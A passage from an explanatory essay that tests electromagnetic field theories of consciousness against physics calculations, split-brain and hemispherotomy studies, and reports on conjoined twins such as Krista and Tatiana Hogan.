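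The authors' 2024 slides include simulations of electromagnetic waves resonating in a box. These waves form clear patterns with sharp edges, but the walls of the box hold them in, and the brain has no such walls. An empty metal box 15 centimetres on each side also has its lowest resonance at about 1.4 billion cycles per second, whereas the brain rhythms that interest field theorists run at tens of cycles per second.

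One of Gómez-Emilsson's examples comes from the Sun. In its outer atmosphere, magnetic field lines sometimes twist, break and join up differently, a process called magnetic reconnection. The energy this releases can throw out trillions of kilograms of matter at thousands of kilometres per second. On Qualia Computing, he presents this as proof that field topology can have effects on a very large scale. In the 2026 essay, he acknowledges that the brain isn't the Sun but says the principle is well established.

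The principle depends on the material. The Sun's atmosphere is a plasma, a gas of charged particles that conducts electricity extremely well. It carries magnetic field lines along as it moves, so they can twist and store energy. How long a conductor can hold a magnetic structure by itself is roughly

τ = μ₀σL²

- τ is the time in which the structure largely fades.
- μ₀ is the magnetic constant, about 1.26 × 10⁻⁶ in standard units.
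- σ is the conductivity, in siemens per metre.
- L is the size of the structure, in metres.

For a solar structure 10,000 kilometres across, with a conductivity of a million siemens per metre, the magnetic diffusion time τ is about four million years. For a 10-centimetre region of brain tissue, at 0.3 siemens per metre, it is about 4 nanoseconds. Magnetic field lines in the brain can't build up a twist and then break and reconnect, because the twist fades almost as soon as the currents that produce it change.

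The brain's magnetic field also has hardly any energy to release. If it averaged 10 picotesla, its total energy would be about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, less than a cell gets by splitting a single molecule of ATP, its usual fuel. Field topology can matter in solar storms, but that doesn't make it more likely to matter in a brain.

Gómez-Emilsson also cites the Aharonov–Bohm effect, in which a magnetic field influences electrons that travel around it without entering it. This shows that the field along a particle's path doesn't always determine what the particle does. But the effect varies smoothly with the amount of magnetic field enclosed by the paths, so it doesn't provide an all-or-nothing edge. It also requires the electrons' waves to stay in phase along the whole route, and the waves of ions in warm, salty fluid fall out of phase almost immediately.

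### When the observer moves

Topology was supposed to give a mind an edge that all observers agree on. Qualia Computing says that switching between observers' frames squeezes and shears a field but never changes its topology. This is true of a shape made up of fixed events, such as the surface of a soap bubble during the seconds before it bursts. It isn't true in general of electric or magnetic field lines, because observers in relative motion disagree about the field's direction as well as about distances and times. What one observer measures as a purely magnetic field can be partly electric for another.

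For the walker in the garden, the Earth's magnetic field adds an electric field of up to 0.07 millivolts per metre. If this points opposite to the field in front of the active patch of cortex, the two cancel about 4.2 centimetres from the patch. Field lines divide at this point and at another on the far side of the patch. Neither point exists for the man on the bench. The two people therefore correctly describe different field topologies inside the woman's head.

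Gómez-Emilsson wrote in the 2023 essay that he wasn't certain the claim held for every topological feature. Creon Levit had raised technical reasons why some might be frame-dependent, and Gómez-Emilsson hadn't yet fully understood the argument.

Some quantities, such as **E**·**B**, are the same for all observers. **E**·**B** is zero wherever the electric and magnetic fields are at right angles. A theorist could use the surface where it is zero as the edge of a mind, and everyone would agree on its position. But nearly all the magnetic field in the woman's brain is the Earth's, so the surface would sweep through her brain if she turned her head to look at the bell, and her backache might leave her experience as a result.

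### Dividing the electric field into basins

The most promising repair divides the field into basins instead of relying on closed loops. On a hillside, a watershed separates the land that drains into one river from the land that drains into another. Electric field lines also run downhill, from high to low potential, so we can group all the points whose lines end at the same low point. Each group is a basin, and the surfaces between basins are called separatrices.

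Basins have several advantages. Their edges are sharp, nobody has to choose a field strength to locate them, and they don't move if an EEG technician chooses a different zero for voltage. Chemists use a similar method to divide the cloud of electrons in a molecule into atoms. Basins also help with privacy. Hardly any current flows from the scalp into the air, so hardly any field lines inside the woman's head cross her scalp. Someone walking past would still draw some of the surfaces differently, but everyone could agree to use the frame in which her head is at rest.

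This approach produces too many basins. The potential has no low points in fluid where cells drive no current, so its low points are at the cells, where current flows into them. A brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, and each usually has at least one such place while it is active. There would be at least billions of basins, nearly all far too small to contain the experience of a garden. The activity of the woman's immediate memory would be spread over a vast number of them, so we could no longer use that memory to identify one pocket as hers.

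Averaging the field over larger distances would remove most of the small basins. A brain has a volume of about 1.2 litres, so if each averaged cube had about one low point, cubes 1 millimetre wide would leave around a million basins, cubes 1 centimetre wide around a thousand, and cubes 10 centimetres wide one or two. A theorist could get almost any number of minds by choosing the scale, which brings back the arbitrary threshold that topology was supposed to remove.

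Even at a suitable scale, the backache and the bell would probably be in different basins. If each depends on its own active patch, each patch has its own low point, and a surface separates them. The low and high points would also swap whenever a patch's current reversed, many times a second.

These surfaces also appear to do nothing. Two cells on either side of one, a hundredth of a millimetre apart, are in almost the same field. Their ion channels respond to the local voltage, regardless of where the field lines through them end. So although the edge is sharp, it has no effect on what the woman does or says.

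### The proposed test

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy recognise that their theory needs evidence from brains. They propose three stages.

1. **Model the field.** Researchers would combine brain imaging, dissection and computer simulation to reconstruct as much as possible of the relevant electromagnetic activity.
2. **Look for edges.** They would search the reconstructed field for closed loops, or other features that draw boundaries, at the sizes that different theories predict.
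3. **Disrupt them.** They would use targeted electromagnetic pulses to break up the edges they had found, and see what happened to people's experience.

If a pulse broke the edge of an experience, consciousness should collapse briefly and then return. If it only affected what was inside the edge, the person would stay conscious but notice something different. Another prediction is that the edges will be found at a broadly consistent scale. For instance, edges around strong local fields would favour Jones's view, while edges around most of the brain would favour McFadden's.

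Failing to find any edges at the second stage would count against the theory. The third stage would be harder to interpret, because pulses strong enough to rearrange the field also make nerve cells fire. If people lost consciousness, a theory based on cells could explain it equally well.

Doctors already use pulses of this kind. A magnetic stimulator produces a field of one or two tesla for less than a thousandth of a second, about a trillion times stronger than the brain's magnetic field measured outside the head. Patients treated for depression often receive ten pulses a second for several seconds, and they stay awake. If breaking up the total pattern of magnetic field lines ended an experience, we would expect these patients to report an interruption. A defender could reply that each lapse is too short to notice, but then the proposed test would need longer disruptions that left cell activity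 unchanged.

No one appears to have completed even the first stage. The 2023 paper promised a technical companion describing which closed boundaries could plausibly occur in simplified brain anatomy. The 2024 slides still listed the modelling and the laboratory tests as next steps, with "resource pending". One of those steps was to check whether the cerebellum's fields fail to form closed pockets, which would fit the fact that people can remain conscious without it. The 2026 essay cites the original paper but no technical companion.

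Percy, Gómez-Emilsson and Fakhri (2024), in *Cessation states*, use computer simulations to explore why experience can stop, for example in deep meditation, while much of the brain's activity continues. Gómez-Emilsson (2025), in *From Neural Activity to Field Topology*, suggests that the rule governing how oscillators influence one another might also control the topology of the fields around them. If so, drugs that alter this rule in the brain could alter the structure of experience. The version posted on Qualia Computing says that these ideas are new and need much work to validate. In its 2026 fundraising appeal, the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), where Gómez-Emilsson works, reported preliminary support for its model of coupled oscillators and promised peer-reviewed papers that year. Support for that model would not show that the brain's field contains pockets.

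According to Gómez-Emilsson, someone still has to identify the right field quantities, find their topological structures in brains at the right scale, and show that the structures change when the unity of experience changes. They must then show that disturbing the structures alters experience in ways that synchrony and information flow don't predict. "None of this is in hand," he writes. He also acknowledges that field topology might be real physics without being the physics that consciousness depends on.

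## What do split-brain patients show?

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. This stops many seizures from spreading. Researchers can also use the surgery to test field theories, because it cuts most of the fibres between the hemispheres but leaves both in one skull, where their electromagnetic fields still overlap.

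### What the cut changes and what it leaves alone

Some surgeons have cut only the corpus callosum, and others have also cut smaller bundles that cross between the hemispheres. Even after a complete cut, pathways deeper in the brain still connect the hemispheres in every patient. Some of these run through midbrain structures that combine signals from both sides of a scene and send the result to both hemispheres.

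The cut does not divide the field. The gap fills with watery fluid, which conducts electricity about six times as well as the brain tissue in the earlier calculation. The small patch of cortex in that calculation produced a field of 0.66 millivolts per metre 2 centimetres away. If the patch were on the inner face of the left hemisphere, a field of roughly that size would reach the right hemisphere before and after the operation. The field's pattern changes, though, because cells that no longer exchange signals fire differently.

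Field theories therefore make different predictions, depending on what they think unites an experience.

| What unites an experience | What should happen after a complete cut |
|---|---|
| The continuity of the field | Experience stays as unified as it was before. |
| Synchrony or a shared rhythm | Unity shrinks to the extent that the hemispheres fall out of step. |
| Strong fields around active circuits | Unity is lost wherever only the cut fibres kept the field strong. |
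| A model of the world in the field of the thalamus | The prediction is unclear. The cut spares the thalamus, but the thalamus has a left and a right half, each connected mainly to its own hemisphere. |
| A closed topological pocket | Nobody can say until someone finds such pockets in a brain. |

These predictions are about experience, but experimenters can observe only patients' speech, behaviour and brain activity. A loss of unity after a complete cut would count against continuity. It would not show that synchronised fields matter more than the synchronised cells that produce them, because a theory based on nerve signals alone also predicts that a complete cut reduces unity.

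### The classic experiments

Early patients seemed remarkably unaffected by the operation. According to *A little history goes a long way*, this led Roger Sperry of the California Institute of Technology to ask what the corpus callosum does. He cut it in cats and monkeys, along with the point where the optic nerves cross, so each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. He then trained an animal with one eye covered and tested it with the other eye covered.

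The left half of what a person sees goes to the right hemisphere, and the right half goes to the left. In people, experimenters can therefore send a picture to one hemisphere without cutting the optic nerves, by flashing it on one side of their view too briefly for the eyes to move. Each hemisphere also mainly controls, and receives touch signals from, the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech.

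In the 1960s, Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga used these facts to question one hemisphere at a time. The neuroscientist Michael Miller gives an example in Fernandez's *New findings in split-brain science* (2025). A patient with closed eyes can name a comb placed in her right hand. When the comb is in her left hand, she can't name it, but she runs it through her hair if asked to use it.

*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reviews these experiments and describes a patient called Joe, who saw the word "Texas" on his left. He drew a cowboy hat with his left hand but could not explain why. In another experiment, Joe saw a digit on his left and guessed aloud what it was, while his left hand pointed up or down to signal a higher or lower number, until he got it right. This looks like two minds playing a guessing game, but it may have been one mind that knew the answer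 all along, found it hard to say, and used the pointing as help.

Another experiment tested whether the hemispheres could combine ideas. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) reports that a patient called J.W. drew a bow and an arrow after seeing one word on each side, as if he had combined the two. But when the words were "hot" and "dog", his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, never a hot dog. The bow and arrow were therefore probably two separate drawings that happened to belong together.

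### What still gets across

Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients behave normally in social situations and say they feel unchanged, although researchers have not observed their daily lives in much detail. Some abilities also survive in laboratory tests. If two sloping lines appear on opposite sides of the point a patient is looking at, she can accurately judge whether they would meet. If one dot appears on the left and another on the right soon afterwards, she can tell whether they look like a single moving dot.

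Some patients can also talk about things in the left half of the scene, not just the right. Johnson (1980) found that three of four patients could correctly say aloud, for example, whether a number on either side was odd or even. All four responded as quickly to things on the left as on the right, but they varied in how well they could name things on the left.

The strongest challenge to the two-minds view came from *Split brain* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017), which tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. Both failed the standard test of comparing things on opposite sides of the visual field. But they knew when something had appeared anywhere in view, and did well above chance at reporting where it was, how it was oriented and what it was. They did equally well answering with the left hand, the right hand or aloud.

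This held even when the patients felt confident, which Pinto and colleagues took as a sign that the patients had consciously seen the object. They concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers. On this view, the hemispheres separately process what is on each side, and one person experiences the results without being able to compare them.

A later experiment suggests that confidence is a less reliable guide. *Visual integration across fixation* describes D.D.C., a patient who was very poor at matching two things on opposite sides but felt very confident that he was right. He could combine information from the two sides when a task forced him to work slowly, one step at a time. His confidence could mean that he experienced both things and misjudged them, or that the hemisphere giving the rating didn't notice what it was missing.

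### Signals that nobody notices

Volz and colleagues think patients can pass Pinto's tests with two separate streams of consciousness. Their main explanation is cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere moves the eyes or a facial muscle very slightly and the other picks up the movement. Patients have years after surgery to learn this. A small movement could easily signal where an object is but not what it is, and in one of Pinto's experiments a patient answering with the "wrong" hand could indicate an object's location but not its identity.

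The best evidence for cross-cueing comes from a patient, L.B. When experimenters flashed numbers from 2 to 9 on his left, he named them correctly but took steadily longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". When there were only two possible numbers, he and another patient took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer to name a number on the left than one on the right.

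Delays of this kind can be a sign of cross-cueing. Pinto and colleagues found no significant delay when patients pointed with the hand opposite the stimulus, and cited this as a reason to reject cross-cueing. Volz and colleagues reply that practice could make cross-cueing very fast, and that each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side. They also note that Pinto and colleagues did not report how long the spoken answers took. Johnson's patients, however, answered simple questions equally quickly for stimuli on either side, so slow and deliberate cueing can't explain all the information that passes between the hemispheres.

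Another possibility is that surviving pathways below the cortex transmit a rough location, even if they can't transmit a shape. Holtzman found that patients can still use locations from both sides of a scene to direct their attention. In their review, De Haan and colleagues accept that all three mechanisms could contribute. Pinto and Volz, who both co-wrote the review, agreed that the evidence could not yet show whether there is one conscious agent or two.

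### Patients with one centimetre left

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) makes the importance of the fibres clearer. It compared three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut with one man, B.T., whose surgeon had to stop early, leaving about a centimetre of fibres at the back. In one test, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other. In another, patients said how many fingers the experimenter was holding up on one side.

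| Patient | Months since surgery | Touch, same hand | Touch, other hand | Fingers on the right | Fingers on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B.T., 1 cm left | 70 or more | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| N.R., complete cut | 6 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| T.J., complete cut | 34 | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| L.J., complete cut | 26 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | No usable result | No usable result |

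Guessing would be right about a quarter or a fifth of the time. T.J. said she felt nothing when the experimenter put an object in her left hand, though she could point with the same hand to where someone touched it. B.T. showed no sign of disconnection in any test, including naming objects in his left hand and saying whether the numbers of fingers on the two sides matched.

Pathways below the cortex were intact in all four, so they were not enough to make the other three perform like B.T. Bekir and colleagues see this as evidence against Pinto's claim that control of the body stays unified. However, there were few trials, and N.R. named three of five objects in his left hand, even though they describe him as failing. B.T. also had much longer to recover than the others, and Discover reports that Pinto's patients had their operations decades before testing.

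*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, by Santander, Bekir and colleagues, used functional MRI, which tracks slow changes in blood oxygen, to see which brain areas become more and less active together in patients from this group. Patients with some fibres left kept widespread links between the hemispheres, while complete cuts caused sweeping disruption. Miller told Fernandez that the corpus callosum has about 250 million fibres but that a small bundle is enough for "full synchrony". He thinks B.T.'s brain rerouted signals through the remaining fibres during the six years after his operation.

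The comparison between B.T. and T.J. is close to the experiment a field theorist would want. In both patients, the hemispheres sit a short distance apart in the same kind of fluid, so their fields overlap about as much in one patient as in the other. The main relevant difference is a centimetre of nerve fibres, yet the man always matched a touch on one hand to the other hand, while the woman did so on 4 of 30 trials.

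B.T.'s fibres show what unified performance needs, and Miller also suggests that they may show what a unified consciousness needs. But the same tests can't determine whether T.J. has two experiences while B.T. has one.

### Whether the hemispheres stay in step

Theories that rely on synchrony predict that brain rhythms in the two hemispheres will become less synchronized after surgeons cut the corpus callosum. *Electrophysiological Evidence for Interhemispheric Connectivity and Communication in Young Human Infants* reports that the surgery does make EEG signals from the two hemispheres less correlated. This agrees with the prediction, but it is hard to tell from scalp recordings how much synchrony remains, because each electrode also picks up some of the field from the other hemisphere.

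Suppose the two hemispheres are completely independent and equally active. An electrode over each one picks up 90% of the signal from its own side and 10% of the signal from the other. The correlation between the electrodes would be

r = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.22

- r is the correlation, which is 0 for unrelated signals and 1 for signals that rise and fall in perfect proportion.

An EEG researcher would remove this 0.22 as an error, since neither hemisphere has affected the other. Yet it comes from the overlap of fields that should unite experience if continuity is enough.

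Some real coordination also survives. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* reports that after a complete cut, activity can remain linked across the hemispheres in part of the visual cortex and in a network involved in thinking about oneself. It attributes this to pathways below the cortex. But an abstract for the 2025 meeting of the Cognitive Neuroscience Society reports simulations in which such pathways could not support widespread coordination.

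Activity in the two hemispheres can also synchronize without communication between them, because both are exposed to the same events. Another abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society describes an attempt to measure this by scanning eight patients while they watched fifteen minutes of film. If each hemisphere follows the film, the activity of the two will match in places. Anyone who argues that synchrony unites experience has to explain whether this kind of synchrony does so too.

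### A hemisphere cut off from the rest

A more drastic operation, hemispherotomy, disconnects most or all of one hemisphere from the other and from the structures beneath it. Surgeons leave the isolated part in the skull with its blood supply. It receives no signals from the senses and can't move the body, so behavior can't reveal whether it is conscious.

In 2020, de Haan and colleagues suggested studying these patients. Michele Colombo and colleagues did so in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex of awake humans* (2025), recording the EEG of ten awake children before and after surgery. After surgery, large waves slower than two cycles per second dominated the isolated cortex, and its mixture of slow and fast rhythms resembled that of deep sleep. The connected hemisphere's EEG resembled wakefulness. The slow waves were still there months or years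 later.

The isolated hemisphere probably shows slow waves because it has lost the fibres that carry signals from the thalamus and brainstem, which normally keep the cortex awake. The waking hemisphere's field passes through the isolated one all day but does not restore waking activity there.

Slow waves are good but indirect evidence that the isolated side has little or no experience. People woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams, and nobody can wake this hemisphere and ask. If it is unconscious, a field theorist can explain this as McFadden explains epileptic seizures, by saying that the activity is too uniform to carry much information. That explanation depends on the pattern in each part of the field. The field is continuous across the child's head whether or not one side is asleep.

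### What McFadden says about the cut

McFadden responds to the objection that split-brain patients seem to have two consciousnesses although their brains still have one field. He argues that fields weaken too quickly with distance to carry conscious information across the brain by themselves, so networks of cells firing in synchrony have to relay and strengthen it. Split-brain surgery cuts those networks, so conscious information in the right hemisphere stays "locked" there and cannot reach the speech centres on the left.

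This fits the results well, but it no longer explains unity by the field's continuity. McFadden says that the brain only ever has one electromagnetic field. If conscious information can be confined to one side of that field, then two pieces of information can belong to the same field without being parts of the same experience. He can still say that fibres synchronise distant cells and that the field unites whatever is synchronised. But then he would predict the same results in these patients as someone who thinks the cells do the uniting.

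Distance also explains less than it seems to, because the field would only have to carry the word "Texas" from the right hemisphere to the left visual area, and intact fibres could take it from there to the speech areas. The visual areas where the cortex first receives the two halves of a scene are largely on the inner faces of the hemispheres, opposite each other. If matching patches are roughly 2 centimetres apart and the speech areas at the front are roughly 10 centimetres away, the field of a small patch, which falls with the cube of the distance, is about 125 times stronger in the opposite visual area than in the speech areas.

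The field apparently doesn't reach that far. At 2 centimetres, a small patch's field is at least 15,000 times weaker than the fields that altered firing in turtle and guinea-pig tissue, although the mollusc's cell responded to a weaker field. Many patches together would produce a stronger field, but it would be mostly broad and lack the fine detail that distinguishes one word from another.

A defender of fields might point out that the information patients can still transfer is fairly coarse. They can often tell where something is when they can't tell what it is, and broad patterns in a field spread further than fine ones. Discover's article on Pinto's results raises the idea of a "non-local" field of consciousness bridging the gap, but favors the explanation that the patients' brains reconnected over time. T.J.'s case supports that explanation, because which finger someone has touched is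 also coarse information, and it didn't cross in her brain although the field did.

The patients also raise a problem for McFadden's claim that two conscious thoughts always interfere with each other because they share one field. Volz and colleagues describe an experiment in which split-brain patients remembered two sequences of patterns, one on each side, while people with intact brains could not remember both. In another, patients searched a display about twice as fast when it was divided between the two sides, while healthy people were no faster. If sharing a field caused the interference, cutting the fibres between the hemispheres should not have removed it.

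So the brain's electromagnetic field, at its natural strength, does not seem able to carry a word or the location of a touch across even a short gap without fibres. These operations don't test whether the field has a smaller role, such as adjusting the timing of cells that are already connected.

### One mind, two minds or something in between

Suppose the woman in the garden has had the operation. She is looking straight ahead, with the blue chair on her left and a watering can on her right, so her right hemisphere registers the chair and her left hemisphere registers the can. Her back hurts near the spine, and this pain probably reaches both hemispheres. De Haan and colleagues cite scans of patients in which touching one side of the trunk near the middle, or hurting one hand, activated both hemispheres.

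On the one-mind view, she experiences the chair, the can and the backache together but can't compare the chair with the can. Pinto and two colleagues defend a view of this kind in *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017). Bayne and Chalmers's distinction between access unity and phenomenal unity makes the one-mind view coherent. The drawback is that it can explain almost any failure to combine information as a failure of access.

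On the two-minds view, one mind experiences the chair and a backache, and another experiences the can and a second backache. Volz and colleagues favour two streams of consciousness, because the right hemisphere can match pictures to words, remember them and choose a response without the speaking hemisphere knowing. They find it hard to believe that anything could do this unconsciously. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter also thinks there are two minds but argues that they belong to one person, because neither thinks of itself as separate from the other. This would explain why patients say they feel unchanged.

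Bayne has proposed that a patient has a single stream of consciousness that switches between the hemispheres. The woman would experience the chair at one moment and the can at the next, without noticing the change. This proposal is supported by patients' tendency to respond to only one half at a time when they see the left half of one face joined to the right half of another. They mostly go by the left half when picking a matching face, whichever hand they use, and mostly by the right half when naming the face. Switching less easily explains how patients can remember two sequences at once, unless one hemisphere can do its share unconsciously.

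In *The Phenomenal Unity of Perceptual Experience*, Crutchfield (2011) discusses partial unity as well as switching. Under partial unity, the woman experiences the chair with the backache and the can with the same backache, but never the chair with the can. This is hard to imagine, because we can't picture being in such a state without picturing the chair and the can together, but minds may still be capable of it.

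If partial unity is possible, Gómez-Emilsson's argument for sharp edges fails, because it depends on the premise that two sensations that each share an experience with a third must also share one with each other. Partial unity is compatible with a theory based on coherence, since activity in each hemisphere can be coherent with activity for the backache without being coherent with activity in the other hemisphere. A theory of closed, separate pockets would rule it out.

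Partial unity differs from the two-minds view mainly in whether there is one backache or two. On both views, the woman would say "my back hurts" and could point to the place with either hand. We can't get the number from the electromagnetic field, because no law of physics determines whether the activity on the two sides is one pattern or two. Thomas Nagel concluded in 1971 that no whole number of minds fits what these patients do. If he was right, there may be no exact number of subjects in the garden, although it seems obvious that either someone feels a pain or nobody does.

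### Why behaviour leaves the number open

De Haan and colleagues suggest a better experiment. A patient would freely choose one of four options and indicate it by imagining something, such as playing a sport, while researchers read the choice separately from each hemisphere's activity. Two independent agents should agree about a quarter of the time, and ten times in a row only about once in a million attempts, so researchers could find out whether the hemispheres choose together.

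If the choices were unrelated, the one-mind view would be much harder to defend, but separate decisions might not mean separate experiences. When healthy people follow several moving objects, each hemisphere tracks those on the opposite side largely by itself, yet people seem to see all the objects at once. If the choices always matched, there could still be two minds, because pathways below the cortex could have carried the decision from one side to the other.

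Brain recordings can add to the behavioural evidence but face a similar difficulty. One experiment measured the P300, a brain wave that may reflect conscious processing, and found that it was smaller when targets appeared on both sides at once than when they appeared on one. The hemispheres therefore influence each other at some stage, perhaps because they share limited resources, but two separate minds that shared resources could also interfere with each other. To infer how many experiences a patient has, researchers need a theory of which influences unite experiences and which only connect them, and field theorists disagree about that.

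## What do twins joined at the brain show?

Twins joined at the head, called craniopagus twins, are close to the opposite of split-brain patients, because there are two brains, and in at least one pair nerve tissue seems to run from one to the other. Children's Hospital Association's *Rare Set of Conjoined Twins Separated in 24-Hour Surgery* (2020) puts them at about one in 2.5 million births and 2% of conjoined twins, while The Walrus' *How Conjoined Twins Are Making Scientists Question the Concept of Self* puts them at 6% of conjoined twins.

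Twins joined at the head vary in how much they share. In some pairs only the skulls are fused, and each brain has its own coverings. In others the brains press against each other or share large veins. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in October 2006, have a single skull that holds all four hemispheres, and scans show what looks like a thin band of tissue between their brains.

### What theorists should expect

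Suppose twins' brains touch but no nerve fibres cross between them. Because no air gap keeps currents out, their fields have overlapped since before birth, much as those of neighbouring regions in a single brain do. If overlapping fields are enough for one experience, these twins should have one mind.

If field strength determines which activity belongs to the same experience, the twins should share experiences across the join more readily than either twin unites activity at the front and back of her own brain. The field of the small patch of cortex in the earlier calculation is about 420 times stronger at 2 centimetres than at 15, so a patch beside the join produces a much stronger field in the nearest part of the sister's brain than at the far end of its own brain.

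Ward and Guevara have the most reason to expect a merged mind in the Hogan twins, because they locate the conscious field in the thalamus and the band of tissue appears to connect the twins' thalami.

If nerve fibres carry the information, brains that only touch should share none of it. In the Hogans, each sister should register some of what happens to the other's body but keep a mind of her own, because the band joining their brains is tiny compared with the connections inside each one. This account is also incomplete, because nobody has worked out how many fibres would turn two minds into one. In the split-brain patient B.T., about a centimetre of the corpus callosum was enough to keep the hemispheres working together.

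### What people have reported about the Hogans

Much of the evidence comes from *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (2011), a New York Times Magazine article by Susan Dominus, who spent five days with the family when the girls were four. Most of the rest comes from two Canadian television documentaries, which the philosopher Tom Cochrane examined closely in *A case of shared consciousness* (2020). He warns that documentary makers tend to pick the most entertaining incidents.

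| Report | Kind of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A band of tissue joins the two thalami. | Medical observation, from scans | Outside neuroscientists saw one image of hundreds, and many hesitated to confirm the exact anatomy. |
| A light flashed at one girl produced a response over the other's visual cortex. | Medical test at age two | Nobody published the results. |
| Krista called a toy turkey that only Tatiana could see a "robin". | A neurologist's informal check | It was a single attempt, and the answer was only close. |
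| Each girl's brain processes signals from one of the other's limbs. | Brain imaging, described in a documentary | The documentary does not say whether the signals concern feeling or movement. |
| Each girl can name things in front of the other and locate touches on her body. | Journalism and film | The girls sometimes failed, and nobody controlled for hints. |
| One girl tastes what the other eats. | Family account, with some support from reporters | Accounts disagree about which girl dislikes ketchup. |
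| They talk to each other in their heads. | Family account and the twins' own report | Nobody has tested it. |

*Shared consciousness and asymmetry*, a 2022 philosophy paper, states that there had been no controlled studies of the twins, and no peer-reviewed experiment seems to have appeared since.

The twins' neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, covered Krista's eyes and put electrodes on her scalp. When a strobe light flashed in Tatiana's eyes, the electrodes recorded a strong response from the back of Krista's brain, where the visual cortex is. The test also worked with the girls' roles reversed. Cochrane thinks a signal from one girl's eyes splits at her thalamus, with one branch going to her own visual cortex and the other crossing the band that connects their brains to reach her sister's.

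Krista's electrodes could also have recorded a response without any nerve signal passing between the twins. They would pick up some of the electric field from Tatiana's visual cortex, just as an electrode over one hemisphere picks up some of the field from the other. A strong response far from the join would be hard to explain this way, but other researchers would need the recordings to check whether there was one.

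Dominus tickled Tatiana's foot where Krista could not see it, and Krista said, "Now do me." She also saw one girl put a hand to her own body and say "Whoa!" when the other gulped juice. David Carmel, a neuroscientist at New York University, suggested to her that one girl might feel tiny movements her sister makes and guess the rest. This could explain the robin. It is a less convincing explanation for how the twins named hidden toys precisely, which Dominus also heard them do, though they may have learned each other's reactions to familiar things.

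The documentaries suggest that the access is uneven. With her own eyes covered, Tatiana could report what either of Krista's eyes saw, while Krista could report what only one of Tatiana's eyes saw. The route of some nerve fibres would explain uneven access more easily than the overlap of two fields alone. But the documentaries show only a few successes, which is too little evidence to establish that the difference is real.

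### Two wills

The reports of sharing also contain plenty of evidence that the girls disagree. At a restaurant, Krista ate some chicken and Tatiana cried that it was "too yucky". Krista insisted it was good and tried to push it into Tatiana's mouth. While getting dressed one morning, each girl announced, "I am just me." According to *God made it so they would never have to be alone*, published in Maclean's, Krista is physically stronger, while Tatiana is more intellectually dominant and better at video games.

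Tom Cochrane thinks it unlikely that the twins have one unified consciousness but finds the idea hard to refute. The twins' quarrels and different tastes are not decisive, because people with dissociative identity disorder may have several personalities within one stream of experience. One twin can sleep while the other is awake, but this is not decisive either, because some animals sleep with half their brain at a time. He gives more weight to which twin controls which movements. If only the twin who calls herself Krista can move Krista's legs, she probably has a feeling of control that her sister lacks.

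An incident from April 2015 gives his case some support. The girls were in a pool when Tatiana had a major seizure, and their grandmother told Maclean's that Krista kept saying she couldn't feel her sister. Because cells fire in step during a seizure, Tatiana's field probably reached Krista's brain more strongly than usual, just when Krista reported losing the connection. McFadden could answer that such a field carries little information. The story also relies on a frightened child's words, but it fits an interruption of ordinary nerve signals better than a merged field.

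Their mother said that afterwards the silent conversations came and went, while shared taste seemed more acute. It would be odd for these two kinds of sharing to change in different directions if a single field simply made the girls' experiences common to both.

### Brains that touch without a nerve bridge

The Hogans alone cannot show whether fields or fibres matter, because both link their brains. To tell which matters, we need twins whose brains lie close together but share no connecting fibres.

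Lori and George Schappell, American twins who died in 2024 at the age of 62, might be such a pair. In a comment on Mind Hacks' *best of both worlds* (2010), a reader recalls the twins saying that scans had shown two separate brains. This is hearsay, and press reports often said instead that they shared about 30% of their brain tissue. The twins led different lives, and George performed as a country singer. If their brains were separate, their case counts against the idea that overlapping fields merge minds. If they shared that much tissue, it suggests that even a large physical connection need not produce one mind, but it can't distinguish the effects of fields from those of nerve fibres.

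Ladan and Laleh Bijani, from Iran, are a better comparison. Their brains were separate but pressed together, and shared a major vein. The twins wanted different careers in different cities. In 2003, at age 29, they chose to be surgically separated despite only about even odds of survival, and both died after the operation. They were plainly two people, even though their brains' electromagnetic fields had overlapped at close range for 29 years.

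As Tom Cochrane's caution about quarrels implies, the Bijanis' different ambitions do not prove that they had two experiences. But a theory on which overlapping fields are sufficient for a single experience implies that the Bijanis shared one without noticing, and most people would sooner reject the theory than accept that.

A field theorist who requires synchrony can avoid this result by saying that the two brains were not synchronised. But as with split-brain patients, a theory based on nerve fibres alone makes nearly the same prediction.

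In *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think information probably passes between conjoined twins as two subjects, perhaps with one brain mechanism supplying it to both at once. Privacy would then depend on technology and consent, and two minds could in principle exchange much more than they do now. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also allow, as a less likely possibility, that the two subjects might repeatedly join and separate as the topology of the field changes, but they do not claim that the twins' minds have merged.

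That is a sensible reading of the evidence, but it means their theory takes a side in a dispute that philosophers have not resolved. If activity can be inside only one closed pocket at a time, as they say, activity in the band between the Hogans cannot be part of both sisters' experiences. Each sister must have her own copy of the experience, made by separate activity in her own pocket.

### Whether one pain can belong to two people

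When Krista's arm hurts and both sisters feel it, there might be two pains that are exactly alike, as with two prints of one photograph, or only one pain, which both sisters have. Philosophers call the second possibility shared consciousness.

Cochrane argues that the twins probably do share some experiences in this sense. His argument has four steps.

1. Neuroscientists have found no central place where the brain collects everything a person experiences.
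2. So each part of an experience is probably located where the brain processes it, and the brain does not copy it to a later stage to make it conscious.
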